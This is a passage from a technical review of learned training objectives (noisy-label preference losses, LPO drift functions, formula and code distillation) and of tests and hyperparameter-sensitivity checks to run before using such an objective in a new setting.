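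The table doesn't show whether more flexible objectives are more or less fragile. The objective found on mixed-quality data collapsed with a fixed g but scored 2681 with a learned one, while learning g lowered the 30% score of the objective found on 10% noise from 3279 to 1771. (The 3279 may be a copying error, because the entry beside it is 3280 and both have a standard error of 83.) Luck in the search may matter too. A search over a larger family should do at least as well on its own data, but on the 10% data, the objective found there with a learned g scored 3724, lower than both the one with a fixed g and the one found at 30%. The standard errors measure variation between agents trained under one objective, not between repeated searches.

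### What flipped labels do

Noise and mixed quality hurt imitation by about the same amount. In the base data, nearly every chosen recording comes from the target agent. Assuming the judge rarely misranks the two agents, the target agent's share of chosen recordings is about 90%, 80% and 70% in the noisy datasets and 75% in the mixed-quality one. The scores for imitation alone follow these shares closely, with 2345 at 80%, 2344 at 75% and 2049 at 70%.

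In mixed-quality data, the comparisons are still correct and carry information that imitation ignores, so an objective that relies on them, like SimPO, does well. In noisy data, a fixed share of the comparisons are reversed.

How much damage these do depends on which pairs an objective pushes on hardest. Write d for log π(chosen) − log π(rejected). A logistic loss pushes hard when d is negative, that is, when the model disagrees with the label, and eases off once d is positive. Alfano and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the objective from the 30% data. It leaves pairs with negative d to the imitation term and pushes harder and harder as d grows. The objective from mixed-quality data with a learned g pushes hard in both directions. They printed simplified formulas for both, from which one can compute the push on d, leaving out the imitation term:

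| d | Logistic loss | Found on mixed quality, g learned | Found on 30% flipped, g learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 4.7 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

(The printed formula for the last column squares d on both sides of zero, which would reward a growing lead for the rejected recording. That contradicts both the description in the text and the requirement that g increase, so the table applies the square only to positive d.)

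Suppose an agent has learned the true preferences and scores the better recording 2 higher in every pair. If 30% of the labels are flipped, d is +2 for 70% of the pairs and −2 for the rest. Under the logistic loss, the correct labels contribute 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.08 and the flipped ones 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.26, about three times as much, so training shrinks the agent's correct 2-point gap. Under the objective learned from mixed-quality data, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones by 5.1 to 1.4. Under the objective learned from data with 30% of labels flipped, the flipped labels contribute nothing.

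This fits the scores at 30% noise, where both objectives with a growing push held up, while the version found on mixed-quality data with a fixed g, which is logistic, collapsed. But an objective with a growing push ignores pairs the model gets wrong, so it can only work if the model starts out roughly right or gets there through imitation.

The logistic loss alone doesn't explain a score of −3828. In the example, the two forces balance when the better recording is ahead by 0.85, so the agent should still favor that recording. The worse of the two agents in the data earns 1700 on average, so an agent that had copied the wrong recordings would score about 1700, and an agent that scores −3828 is doing something neither recorded agent did.

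The likely reason is that SimPO has no imitation term. Like ρ, d can rise while both recordings become less probable, and nothing in SimPO keeps the agent close to the behaviour in the data. Alfano and colleagues also observe that objectives with an imitation term did much better under noise, while those without one did better on mixed-quality data.

The learned objective that collapsed had an imitation term, but probably a weak one. With g fixed, the search always returned CPO with only the imitation weight and the factor β changed. CPO itself scored 2000 at 30% noise, so the search made a fairly robust objective fragile by tuning these two numbers to cleaner labels. The paper states that the search chose a low imitation weight for noisy data and a high one for mixed-quality data. But it cites these weights as evidence that imitation protects against noise, which would require the reverse,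 so the paper probably swapped the two.

Which objective does worse under label noise also depends on the task. Alfano and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the expert earns 2100 and the weaker agent 900. With 10% of labels flipped, SimPO scored 1794 and IPO 739. On the Three-legged-ant task at the same noise level, IPO scored 3162 and SimPO 2314. IPO may have done worse on Hopper because it depends on its reference model, and the Hopper agents began with random behaviour while the Ant agents began with a trained policy.

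### From the robot to language models

The most flexible discovered objectives performed poorly when Alfano and colleagues used them unchanged to train language models. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the dense data of the robot task, where the inputs to the objectives stayed between −14 and −8.

Log-probabilities from an earlier round of the language model experiments suggest how far the new inputs could lie outside the range of −14 to −8. At the end of training, chosen answers averaged −0.61 under ORPO and −1.17 under a new objective called CoLPO, while rejected answers averaged −2.98 and −11.38 respectively. The difference d between chosen and rejected answers was therefore about 10 under CoLPO, whereas two inputs within that range can differ by at most 6. The simplified objective from mixed-quality data contains d³, so its push at d = 10 is about 70 times its push at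 d = 0. This may have caused the poor results, but that is conjecture.

They then wrote an objective by hand, TA-MPO, using what they had learned from the robot experiments. It had the highest raw win rate in all three language model settings they tried, and the highest length-controlled win rate in two of them.

So only the principle carried over to language models, not the function that embodied it. One reason is that a learned function keeps the scale of the robot task, while a principle such as "keep pushing after the model ranks a pair correctly" has no scale. Whoever writes the new objective chooses new constants for the new inputs and can add a safeguard where the old function would have worked badly.

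That also makes the evidence for the principle harder to interpret, because the person who writes the new objective adds knowledge that the search never had. CoLPO, their earlier hand-written objective, illustrates this. It combines imitation with a reward for d that stops at d = 5. Once the chosen answer is ahead, it keeps pushing only while that answer's log-probability is above −1, so that the model can't widen the gap by making both answers improbable. They trained Gemma-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 7,000 real preference pairs and compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, with another language model as judge:

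| Objective | Win rate, % | Length-controlled win rate, % | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | 16.8 | 13.2 | 3016 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 19.3 | 1679 |
| CPO | 26.0 | 21.1 | 1623 |
| CoLPO | 31.9 | 24.0 | 2391 |

CoLPO's lead over CPO falls from 6.0 points to 2.9 after the correction for length. The result for SLiC matters more for the principle. SLiC, tested here with an imitation term and the same cutoff of 5, also keeps increasing d until it reaches 5, but it came last. The main difference between the two is CoLPO's condition on the chosen answer's log-probability, which the researchers added by hand. On this evidence, continuing to increase d helps a language model only in combination with such a condition, and the condition may account for most of the benefit. Training CPO with the same condition would help to separate the two effects. All four objectives also shared one learning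 rate and one β, so part of the ranking could be due to tuning.

The 2024 version of the study reported a more direct success, in which a discovered loss did better than ORPO when used for fine-tuning on mixed-quality data. The family of losses in that version had no learned g, so the search had less room to fit the robot data. A learned function can therefore sometimes transfer to language models, though beating one hand-written baseline is modest evidence.

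### Other studies of noisy preferences

Work on language models with deliberately flipped labels supports the account of which pairs harm training. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and tested on clean pairs. Every method got worse as noise increased, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to it. Two variants that apply the same noise correction to every pair declined more slowly but still got noticeably worse at the higher rates. The paper's proposed method did best throughout. It weakens the parts of an update that conflict with the model's current ranking and stops a few extreme pairs from dominating, much as the evolved objective ignores pairs that the model contradicts.

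In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and estimate the weights during training. The method's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. Its advantage over DPO suggests that the weighting does more than undo the flips, perhaps because the supposedly clean labels also contained errors. They also prove that, with one label per comparison, no method can identify every flipped pair unless the true differences in quality grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so pairs of similar quality remain a problem for any objective.

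Training objectives that are robust to noise can perform worse on cleaner data. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained language models to write reward functions for planning health workers' calls. Without added noise, the most cautious setting of its method, DPO-PRO, had an average reward of 781, compared with 877 for DPO. At the highest noise level, the same setting averaged 499 and DPO averaged 400. At the middle level, a third method had the highest average. The best choice depends on how noisy the data are, which users of real preference data seldom know.

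Improving the data may be easier than finding an objective that tolerates bad data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on that of the rejected ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept the training procedure fixed, varied the dataset, and found that a smaller curated mixture did better than larger individual datasets. Neither paper studies learned objectives, but both findings mean that the result of comparing objectives on one dataset depends partly on that dataset.

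### Other models

Changing the model's size can also reverse a ranking. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using the same code for every objective. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO reached 38.7% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, SimPO was the best method at 85.8%, and DPO reached 83.9%. Among the methods without reinforcement learning, plain imitation fell from first at the smaller size to last at the larger one, where it reached 76.4%.

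Much of that reversal comes from the format of the answers, because the strict scoring rule accepts only answers in the expected format. Under a more lenient rule, the 7-billion-parameter models trained with SimPO and with imitation practically tie, at about 80.9% and 80.3%. The lead over DPO is also small for a test of 1,319 problems. A software bug kept the random seed from taking effect in most runs, so the results at this size don't show how much training runs vary.

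Li also compared 20 preference objectives, including DPO, at 1.5 billion parameters with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons, and only SimPO was significantly worse. This fits the small gains of the objectives discovered for language models. The objectives may still differ, because ORPO's mean was 4.1 points above DPO's and five runs per objective can easily miss a difference of that size. Each variant also used its published default settings.

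Rankings also shift between models of similar size. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports MT-Bench scores for about ten objectives on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. ORPO scored below DPO on Llama 3 (8.8 versus 9.1) but above it on Mistral (9.1 versus 8.9). These differences are only a few times the variation between training runs estimated earlier for this benchmark. KTO's results are harder to attribute to noise, because it matched DPO on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but scored a full point lower on Mistral.

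## Networks, formulas and code as forms of the objective

The objectives that Alfano and colleagues learned on a robot were small neural networks, and the main idea in them helped language models only after people rewrote it by hand. The form of an objective may therefore affect how well it transfers. A network can represent almost any function, including many that are useless outside the discovery setting. A formula is easier to check and edit, and code from a language model tends to resemble something people already use. The best evidence concerns Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), because researchers have produced versions of it in all three forms.

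### The drift function

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, designed LPO to replace the clip in PPO. With r for the probability ratio and A for the advantage, the policy maximises the average of

r·A − f(r, A)

where f, the drift function, is a penalty on changing the policy. PPO fits this template, with the drift function

max(0, (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))·A)

With ε = 0.2, A = 1 and r = 1.5, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces 1.5 to the clipped value of 1.2. LPO uses a small neural network for f.

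A theoretical framework called mirror learning sets three conditions on the drift function:

1. It is never negative.
2. It is zero when the new policy equals the current one, where r = 1.
3. Its gradient is also zero there.

If f meets these conditions, an exact update never lowers the expected return, and the return converges to the best possible value as the number of updates grows. In outline, keeping the current policy scores zero, because its average advantage over itself and its penalty are both zero. The best new policy therefore scores at least zero. Since the penalty can't be negative, the new policy's average advantage is also at least zero, so it is no worse than the old one.

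The third condition stops the policy from getting stuck. With a penalty of 2|r − 1|, the penalty for making an action with an advantage of 1 more likely would always exceed the gain, so training could end at a poor policy.

Lu and colleagues designed the network so that the conditions hold whatever weights the search picks. Each of its eight inputs contains a factor of 1 − r or log r, so all of them are zero at r = 1. The network has no bias terms (constants added inside a layer), so its output there is also zero. A final step subtracts a millionth from the output and replaces negative results with zero, so f is never negative and is flat in a tiny interval around r = 1. When Jackson and colleagues gave LPO information about training progress, they kept this guarantee by multiplying every input by 1 − r or log r.

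The conditions concern only the function, so the guarantee does not depend on which environments the search used. But the guarantee assumes exact advantages and an update that finds the best new policy, whereas a real run estimates advantages from samples and takes a few gradient steps.

The guarantee also sets no minimum speed. Suppose the flat interval extends a millionth to each side, f rises with a slope of 1 just beyond it, and an action has an advantage of 0.5. Each exact update would then raise the action's probability by one part in a million, or about 0.15% over 1,500 updates.

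The conditions also do not separate good drift functions from bad ones. A drift function that is zero everywhere satisfies all three, and the objective is then PPO without its clip, which did badly in the tests by Schulman and colleagues. PPO has the same guarantee as LPO. The conditions therefore support stability under ideal assumptions but give no reason to expect LPO to keep an advantage over PPO.

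### Reading a formula off the network

The search for LPO used a single environment, the four-legged robot Ant in the Brax simulator, and ran for 672 rounds with a population of 32. It started close to PPO because Lu and colleagues added PPO's drift function to the network's output before the final step. A network that output zero would have left PPO almost unchanged.

LPO then outperformed PPO on other Brax robots, using the simulator's default settings for PPO without tuning them for LPO. These settings, such as the training length and the number of passes over each batch, differ between robots, so LPO's advantage held when both the environment and the hyperparameters changed.

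To understand what the network had learned, Lu and colleagues plotted the slope of the objective over a range of r and A. They picked out two features and wrote a formula that reproduces them:

- for A ≥ 0, f = max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)), with x = (r − 1)·A
- for A < 0, f = max(0, x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6)), with x = log(r)·A

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, almost equals its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The first penalty is therefore negligible for small positive x, at about x³/12. The formula meets the third condition over a useful range of r, but the network's construction ensures it only over a tiny interval.

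One feature of the formula is that it limits the push toward actions that look very good. The push continues beyond the point where PPO's clip stops it, but weakens as the probability ratio r grows. At r = 2, the slope is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 and only 0.54 for an advantage of 3. Lu and colleagues suggest that this protects the policy from extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

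The other feature is a limit on how far the formula lowers r for actions that look bad. For an advantage of −1, it lowers r to about 0.56 and pushes it back up if it falls further. This keeps the agent trying actions it might otherwise abandon. On Ant, policies trained with either the network or the formula stayed more random than those trained with PPO.

Lu and colleagues named the formula Discovered Policy Optimisation. Over ten seeds per environment, it matched LPO and beat PPO on most of the Brax robots. The formula leaves out sharp spikes in the network's slope near r = 1, and adding them did not improve the results. For this objective, a two-line formula kept the useful parts of the network and transferred about as well.

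A formula derived from a network can also have the network's faults. Lu and colleagues warn that LPO may have overfitted to details of Brax's PPO code, which is tuned for speed over efficient use of data. If the two features depend on such details, writing them as a formula does not remove the dependence.

### Five ways to produce an objective

In their comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues produced LPO's drift function in five ways:

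| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | Evolution strategies tune the weights using the returns of trained agents | Network |
| Same-size copy | A second network learns to reproduce the first one's outputs | Network |
| Smaller copy | The same, with layers half as wide | Network |
| Fitted formula | An evolutionary search looks for a formula that reproduces the outputs | Formula |
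| Language-model proposal | GPT o3-mini starts from PPO, writes new code and receives its score | Code |

The three middle methods are forms of distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher. They use artificially generated inputs, so fitting the student needs no further experience from the environments. However, Goldie and colleagues periodically trained agents with each network copy on the original environments and kept the version that did best.

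Goldie and colleagues ran everything twice, once with Ant as the only discovery environment and once with four MinAtar games (Freeway, Space Invaders, Asterix and Breakout). The test set contained these five environments plus the robots Humanoid, Hopper and Walker, the pole-balancing task Cartpole, and Craftax-Classic, a survival game. This left nine unseen environments for objectives learned on Ant and six for those learned on MinAtar. They divided each return by the mean return of the directly learned network in the same environment, then averaged the middle half of the results over 16 seeds. They also compared the methods by number of samples needed, running time and ease of interpretation.

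The language model's code performed significantly worse than the other versions in the discovery environments but best in unseen ones. The other four versions performed similarly to one another, although the copies often did slightly better than the original in unseen environments. This ranking doesn't include PPO, so it doesn't show whether the code also beat PPO.

Goldie and colleagues attribute the code's success to its similarity to PPO, which already works in many environments. This explanation can be checked against the published functions. The table gives the slope of each objective with respect to r at ε = 0.2, where a positive slope makes the action more likely.

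| A | r | PPO | Discovered Policy Optimisation | Code found on Ant | Code found on MinAtar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.73 | −3.55 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.51 | −6.43 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.97 | −1 |

The code found on Ant applies no penalty when r is between 0.82 and 1.22, nearly the same range as PPO's clip. Outside this range, it is closer to Discovered Policy Optimisation, because it keeps increasing the probability of good actions and raises that of bad actions back up when r falls below about 0.6.

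The code found on MinAtar differs more from PPO than the Ant code does, though it still satisfies the three drift conditions. It strongly pushes the probability of good actions back down once r passes about 1.19, and it doesn't limit how far the probability of bad actions can fall. Closeness to PPO therefore explains the Ant code's transfer better than the MinAtar code's.

Hyperparameters may be another reason. The language model's code ran with settings tuned for PPO in each test environment, with learning rates ranging from 0.0003 on Ant to 0.01 on Breakout. Objectives that resemble PPO are likely to benefit most from such settings. In the same study's experiments with learned optimisers, the language model's code also used a learning rate tuned for each environment. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to using a few trial runs in the test environments. A user who cannot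 run such trials should expect worse results.

Because searches take a lot of compute, Goldie and colleagues learned each algorithm with a single seed, so their experiments don't show how much the results of another search would differ. The language model's code did best in unseen environments after both the Ant and the MinAtar search, which makes pure luck less likely, but two searches are very few.

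### Do formulas generalise better?

Chen and colleagues (2023), who discovered the optimiser Lion by searching over programs, suggested that symbolic algorithms should generalise better than networks. The argument is appealing because a short formula can store fewer peculiarities of the discovery setting. But Goldie and colleagues concluded that fitting a formula to a network is unlikely to improve performance. The formulas did about as well as the network copies for LPO. For learned optimisers, which have more inputs, two formulas fitted to networks from MinAtar produced invalid numbers in new environments.

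Fitting a formula to a network's outputs can also lose properties that the designers built into the network. The formula fitted to the Ant network satisfies all three drift conditions, but the one fitted to the MinAtar network does not, at least as printed. For advantages below 1.74, it is approximately (r − 1)·A/1.74 near r = 1, which is negative for a good action that has become less likely and has a slope of 0.57A at r = 1 instead of zero. The objective's gradient at that point is therefore 0.43A, compared with A in PPO, which is much like lowering the learning rate. Goldie and colleagues may have passed the formula's output through the network's final step, which would formally restore the conditions.

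Their study does not settle Chen and colleagues' claim, because these formulas came from imitating networks, whereas Lion came from a direct search over programs. Goldie and colleagues left out direct search because of the computation it requires. The search for Lion evaluated 30,000 functions per seed, and in reinforcement learning each evaluation also has to simulate an environment. Programs with different structures are also harder to run in parallel on one graphics processor than networks that differ only in their weights.

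In image classification, EvoMAL's directly evolved formulas transferred to CIFAR-100 better than ML3's loss networks. However, the two methods also search differently, so form alone may not explain the difference.

### Copying a network into another network

It is surprising that copying the teacher into a student network of the same size improves performance, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Goldie and colleagues suggest that imitation acts as regularisation. The student reproduces the broad shape of the teacher's function and may miss small irregularities that suited only the discovery environments. The artificial inputs also cover a wider range than a training run would. But if the teacher's function is wrong in a large region that no training run reached, the student learns the same error.

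For LPO, copying at the same size improved transfer from MinAtar without harming results in the discovery environments. Goldie and colleagues also tried both sizes of copy on Learned Policy Gradient, whose network has about 200,000 parameters, training it on random grid worlds and testing it on MinAtar. Both copies had higher average returns than the original, but their results were more uncertain, and the same-size copy's interval overlapped the original's. Goldie and colleagues suspect that a network this large benefits more from regularisation.

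Expressing Learned Policy Gradient as a formula was not practical. It has 19 inputs and reads a sequence of steps, so a formula covering a window of 20 steps would have 380 variables. There was also no suitable algorithm for a language model to start from, because no hand-written algorithm in the literature has the same undefined prediction vector.

Distillation depends on a good teacher. When a directly learned optimiser failed on Ant, its distilled copies did badly too. Goldie and colleagues recommend trying a same-size copy because it takes few resources, but they found that smaller copies risk a larger drop in performance and offer less improvement.

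### Code that passes its first checks

Code from a language model can break a mathematical requirement without any visible error in the discovery setting. Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, measured how often this happens for kernels, which are functions that give the similarity of two inputs. The study is only an analogy here because it does not concern training objectives. A valid kernel must be symmetric, and the table of similarities for any set of inputs must have no negative eigenvalues. Like the drift conditions, this requirement covers every possible input, but a test can cover only some of them.

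Suwandi and colleagues asked language models for 40 kernel programs in each of three rounds. They first tested each program on eight random sets of 12 points in two dimensions. If it passed, they tested it on 84 sets with up to 32 dimensions and very different scales, and checked that the similarity of two points did not depend on which other points were present.

| Round | Passed the first screen | Of these, failed the wider tests |
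|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 12 |
| Second, same prompt | 31 | 18 |
| Third, with a proof sketch before the code | 37 | 8 |

Most failures in the second round came from programs that normalised by statistics of the whole batch. Two of the preference losses from the DiscoPOP search also use batch statistics, so their loss on one pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. In the third round, most of the remaining failures were coding errors in programs whose proofs were correct, such as a list of parameters sized for two dimensions.

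The remedy resembles LPO's design. In the main search, agents write only a component of the kernel, and fixed code assembles the kernel in a way that keeps it valid. When Suwandi and colleagues applied the wider tests to 35 programs from a later search, none gave an invalid kernel. Six stopped with an error on 16-dimensional inputs, which is safer than returning a wrong result that nobody notices.

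### Starting from a known method

LPO and the language model's code both started from PPO, which may have mattered more for transfer than the form of the objective did. Lu and colleagues also trained a version that didn't start from PPO, LPO-Zero, on several Brax robots. It learned a clip much like PPO's for bad actions but did far worse than LPO overall. The search for LPO-Zero used 350 accelerators for two days, while the search for LPO used four graphics processors for the same time. LPO-Zero was still improving when its search stopped, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

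An objective that stays close to a known method is unlikely to do much better or worse than that method. The code found on Ant matches PPO while r is between about 0.82 and 1.2, so any gain or loss relative to PPO must come from updates that move r outside that range.

Such a gain can be small. In the log of the search that produced this code, PPO scored 0.970 and the language model's first working proposal scored 0.975, a lead of half a per cent that could easily be noise. The next two proposals scored 0.941 and 0.630. Goldie and colleagues chose the best scorer in the discovery environment, so no later proposal can have beaten the first.

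Language models can also do worse than a known method when they have no working code to build on. In their later benchmark of language-model agents, Goldie and colleagues mostly gave the agents empty functions that specified only inputs and outputs. An agent could have filled these in with the standard algorithm, but the best agent produced valid code in only 71% of attempts when it had to write one component and 41% when it had to write all of them. Even when Goldie and colleagues repeated the single-component tasks until every agent had three valid solutions, no agent reached the rating of the standard implementations. But when agents in an earlier benchmark started from complete code, they mostly just tuned hyperparameters.

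The kernel study offers some evidence, again only by analogy, that restricting a search to known parts can worsen its results. Suwandi and colleagues compared their open search with one that could only combine existing kernels. The open search did better in 11 of 12 paired comparisons and reduced error on unseen problems by about 8%. It could go beyond known kernels and still produce valid ones because the assembly code enforced validity. Similarly, LPO's search can move its network far from PPO without breaking the drift conditions. But those conditions are much weaker than a guarantee of good training, so the further an objective moves from PPO, the less PPO's record in other environments counts as evidence for it.

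## Tests before using a learned objective in a new setting

Someone who wants to use a published objective in a new setting can find many of its faults before doing a full training run. It makes sense to run the tests from quickest to slowest, starting with a plot that takes minutes and ending with repeated full runs on several datasets. If the objective fails an early test, the later ones can wait until someone has repaired it. An objective that passes every test may still fail in the new setting, because each test misses certain faults.

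### Plotting the loss and its slope

The user needs to know which inputs the new setting will produce to choose which part of the curve to plot. Running the starting model once over a batch of data gives the inputs at the start of training. A log from a training run with the standard objective gives a rough range for the rest. In preference training, the log should record ρ for each pair, so that the user can multiply it by any β. In reinforcement learning, it should record the probability ratio and the advantage.

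The user then compares this range with the inputs during the search. If the researchers did not publish those inputs, the user can recover them by repeating one of the original training runs. Suppose βρ stayed between −2 and 3 during a search, and a DPO run in the new setting gives values between −5 and 10, with 40% of them above 3. The search did not test the objective on that 40%. If the objective's slope changes sign between 3 and 10, or grows quickly there, the objective needs a repair or a smaller β.

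A separate test should check the sign of the loss's slope at the start of training. A preference loss should slope downwards at ρ = 0, and a classification loss should raise the correct class's probability when every class has probability 1/n. The wrong sign is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the loss will fail. DiscoPOP has the wrong sign, and it trained well at some values of β and badly at others.

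The size of the loss's slope matters too. Goldie and colleagues print a language-modelling loss that an agent wrote during their benchmark. It subtracts 0.1 from the network's score for the correct token, multiplies all scores by 10, and applies cross-entropy with a little label smoothing, plus a small term that rewards confident predictions. At the start of training, its slope with respect to the correct token's score is about −9.5, compared with −1 for plain cross-entropy, so the first steps of gradient descent would be almost ten times as long.

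The factor of 10 also changes what the trained model's scores mean. This loss multiplies score differences by 10, so two tokens whose scores differ by 0.3 have odds of 20 to 1. Ordinary sampling, without that factor, gives odds of only 1.35 to 1, so the text would be close to random. A user would have to multiply the scores by 10 before sampling, unless the surrounding code already does.

A plot can't show where the learned objective will push the inputs, because the plotted range of inputs comes from a run under a different objective. It also can't show whether an objective with a smooth curve will train a good model. For an objective with many inputs, such as Learned Policy Gradient, a plot covers only a few slices of the function.

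### Running the code at the extremes

The next test is to compute the loss and its gradient at the ends of the expected range and well beyond them, in the number format that training will use. Any infinite or invalid result is a warning. The format matters because the largest number in float16, an older 16-bit format, is 65,504, so eˣ overflows once x passes 11.1. In bfloat16, it overflows only near 88.7. An objective found in bfloat16 can therefore fail in float16 on the same inputs.

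The gradient needs a separate check because it can be invalid even when the loss is finite. Some code computes two formulas for every input and then selects one. If the discarded formula contains log p and p is 0, the selected loss can still be finite. But automatic differentiation multiplies the infinite slope of the discarded formula by zero, and the result is NaN.

The same script can check whether the code depends on details of the discovery setting. If an example's loss changes when the user moves it from a batch of two to a batch of 64, the objective uses batch statistics, and the batch size was part of the discovery setting. Running the code with a different number of classes or a different sequence length exposes hard-coded sizes. These checks take seconds, but they don't show whether training will ever reach the extremes or diverge for another reason.

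### Short training runs

Two short training runs, each perhaps 5% of the planned length, replace the guessed inputs with real ones. The user trains once with the learned objective and once with the standard one, using the same data and seed, and logs a histogram of the inputs at regular intervals. A growing share of inputs outside the range seen during discovery is a warning. In preference training, the user should also log the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, since ρ can rise while both answers become less probable.

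Gradient norms, which measure the overall size of each update before clipping, help explain an early advantage. If the norm under the learned objective is always five times the norm under the standard one, the objective may simply be acting as a higher learning rate. If the ratio falls steadily, it may be acting as a learning-rate schedule. Isolated spikes can be a sign of instability. The log should also record how often gradient clipping shrinks an update. If clipping occurs in 2% of steps under the standard objective and 90% under the learned one, the clipping threshold largely determines the learned objective's step size, and the comparison depends on a setting chosen for the standard objective.

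For language models, the third quantity to log is the divergence from the reference model. The user samples answers from the model in training and averages

log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer)

over them. Suppose two models win 60% of comparisons with the starting model, and the average is 4 under DPO and 12 under the learned objective. The second model has changed much more for the same gain, so it is more likely to have lost other abilities. The answers must come from the model in training, because averaging over the answers in the preference data does not estimate the KL divergence.

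Short runs are good for finding crashes and inputs that drift out of range. They miss faults that appear late in training, and short-horizon bias makes them a poor basis for rejecting an objective that starts slowly.

### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

Short runs also take little enough compute that the user can run a sweep, training with several values of the learning rate and, for preference objectives, of β. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to read the resulting curve of performance against one hyperparameter. If performance is nearly flat over a wide range, the algorithm is insensitive to that hyperparameter, and choosing a value for deployment should be easy. If performance changes a lot within a narrow region, the choice may be difficult. If the curve is still rising at the end of the range, the best value may lie outside it, and the user should extend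 the sweep before drawing conclusions.

A curve for one dataset doesn't show whether the same value works on the next. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure for this. They first put scores from different environments on a common scale. If P is the average score for one setting in one environment, and P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all scores observed in that environment, the normalised score is

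(P − P₅) / (P₉₅ − P₅)

With P₅ = 200 and P₉₅ = 4,200, a score of 3,400 becomes 0.8. They then define

sensitivity = (mean over environments of the best score in each) − (best mean score of any single setting)

The first term is the score with separate tuning for every environment, and the second is the score with one setting for all of them. The measure works equally well with datasets. In this invented example, a standard and a learned objective each train with three learning rates on datasets A and B:

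| Learning rate | Standard, A | Standard, B | Standard, mean | Learned, A | Learned, B | Learned, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With the learning rate tuned separately for each dataset, the standard objective scores 0.80 and the learned one 0.90. With one learning rate for both datasets, they score 0.78 and 0.68, so their sensitivities are 0.02 and 0.22. The learned objective is better only for someone who can tune it on every new dataset.

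The score with one shared setting equals the separately tuned score minus the sensitivity. A new objective therefore loses its advantage under a shared setting if it raises sensitivity by more than it raises the tuned score. Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity and tuned score against each other, and a diagonal line through the standard algorithm separates the cases where the advantage remains from those where it is lost.

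The study applied the method to PPO and six variants that normalise its observations, advantages or value targets. It tested 625 combinations of four hyperparameters on five simulated robots, running each algorithm 200 times per combination and robot, for more than 4.3 million runs in all. None of the variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised the tuned score, but two of them raised sensitivity by more, so they did worse than plain PPO when all the robots shared one setting. Some practitioners use such normalisation to make tuning easier.

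Few users can do 200 runs per setting, and with few runs the measure is biased upwards. For example, suppose someone tries nine settings on four datasets, with one run each, and the choice of setting makes no difference. If the noise in each score has standard deviation σ, the best of the nine scores on each dataset will be about 1.49σ too high on average. The best mean over the four datasets will be about 0.74σ too high, because averaging over four datasets halves the noise. The calculated sensitivity would then be about 0.74σ, although the true sensitivity is zero.

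How a test scores diverged runs also matters. Adkins and colleagues left out settings that diverged in more than 10% of runs and averaged the others over the runs that did not diverge. An objective that diverges once in 20 runs is therefore not penalized. Counting a diverged run as the worst possible score, or reporting the share of diverged runs separately, is safer for a learned objective, whose stability is itself in doubt.

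Adkins and colleagues also warn that adding easy environments, where every hyperparameter setting does well, can make an algorithm look less sensitive to its hyperparameters. Two algorithms can also have the same sensitivity even if one needs careful tuning of a single hyperparameter and the other of dozens. The researchers therefore count how many hyperparameters a user must tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. The ranking of PPO and one of its variants changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned, so a comparison that tunes one objective more thoroughly than the other can rank them wrongly.

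### Full runs against a tuned baseline

If the learned objective is still a candidate, the user can train to the planned length. The standard objective should get the same number of tuning trials as the learned one, and the best settings for each should fall inside the range searched rather than at its edge. The final comparison should use new random seeds, because scores from the tuning runs partly reflect the luck that helped select those settings.

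With five runs of each objective, the difference between the means has to exceed about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. Many of the gains reported for learned objectives are smaller than that. If the difference is below this threshold and more runs are too expensive, the comparison can't show which objective is better.

One unusual run can distort the mean when there are only a few runs, so Goldie and colleagues report interquartile means in their benchmark, which leave out the lowest and highest quarter of the scores. Suppose eight runs give accuracies of 12, 81, 82, 82, 83, 83, 84 and 84%. The ordinary mean is 73.9%, and the interquartile mean, over the middle four, is 82.5%. The interquartile mean better describes a typical run, but it excludes the run that scored 12%. Someone who wants to know whether an objective is stable also needs the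 worst score and the number of failures.

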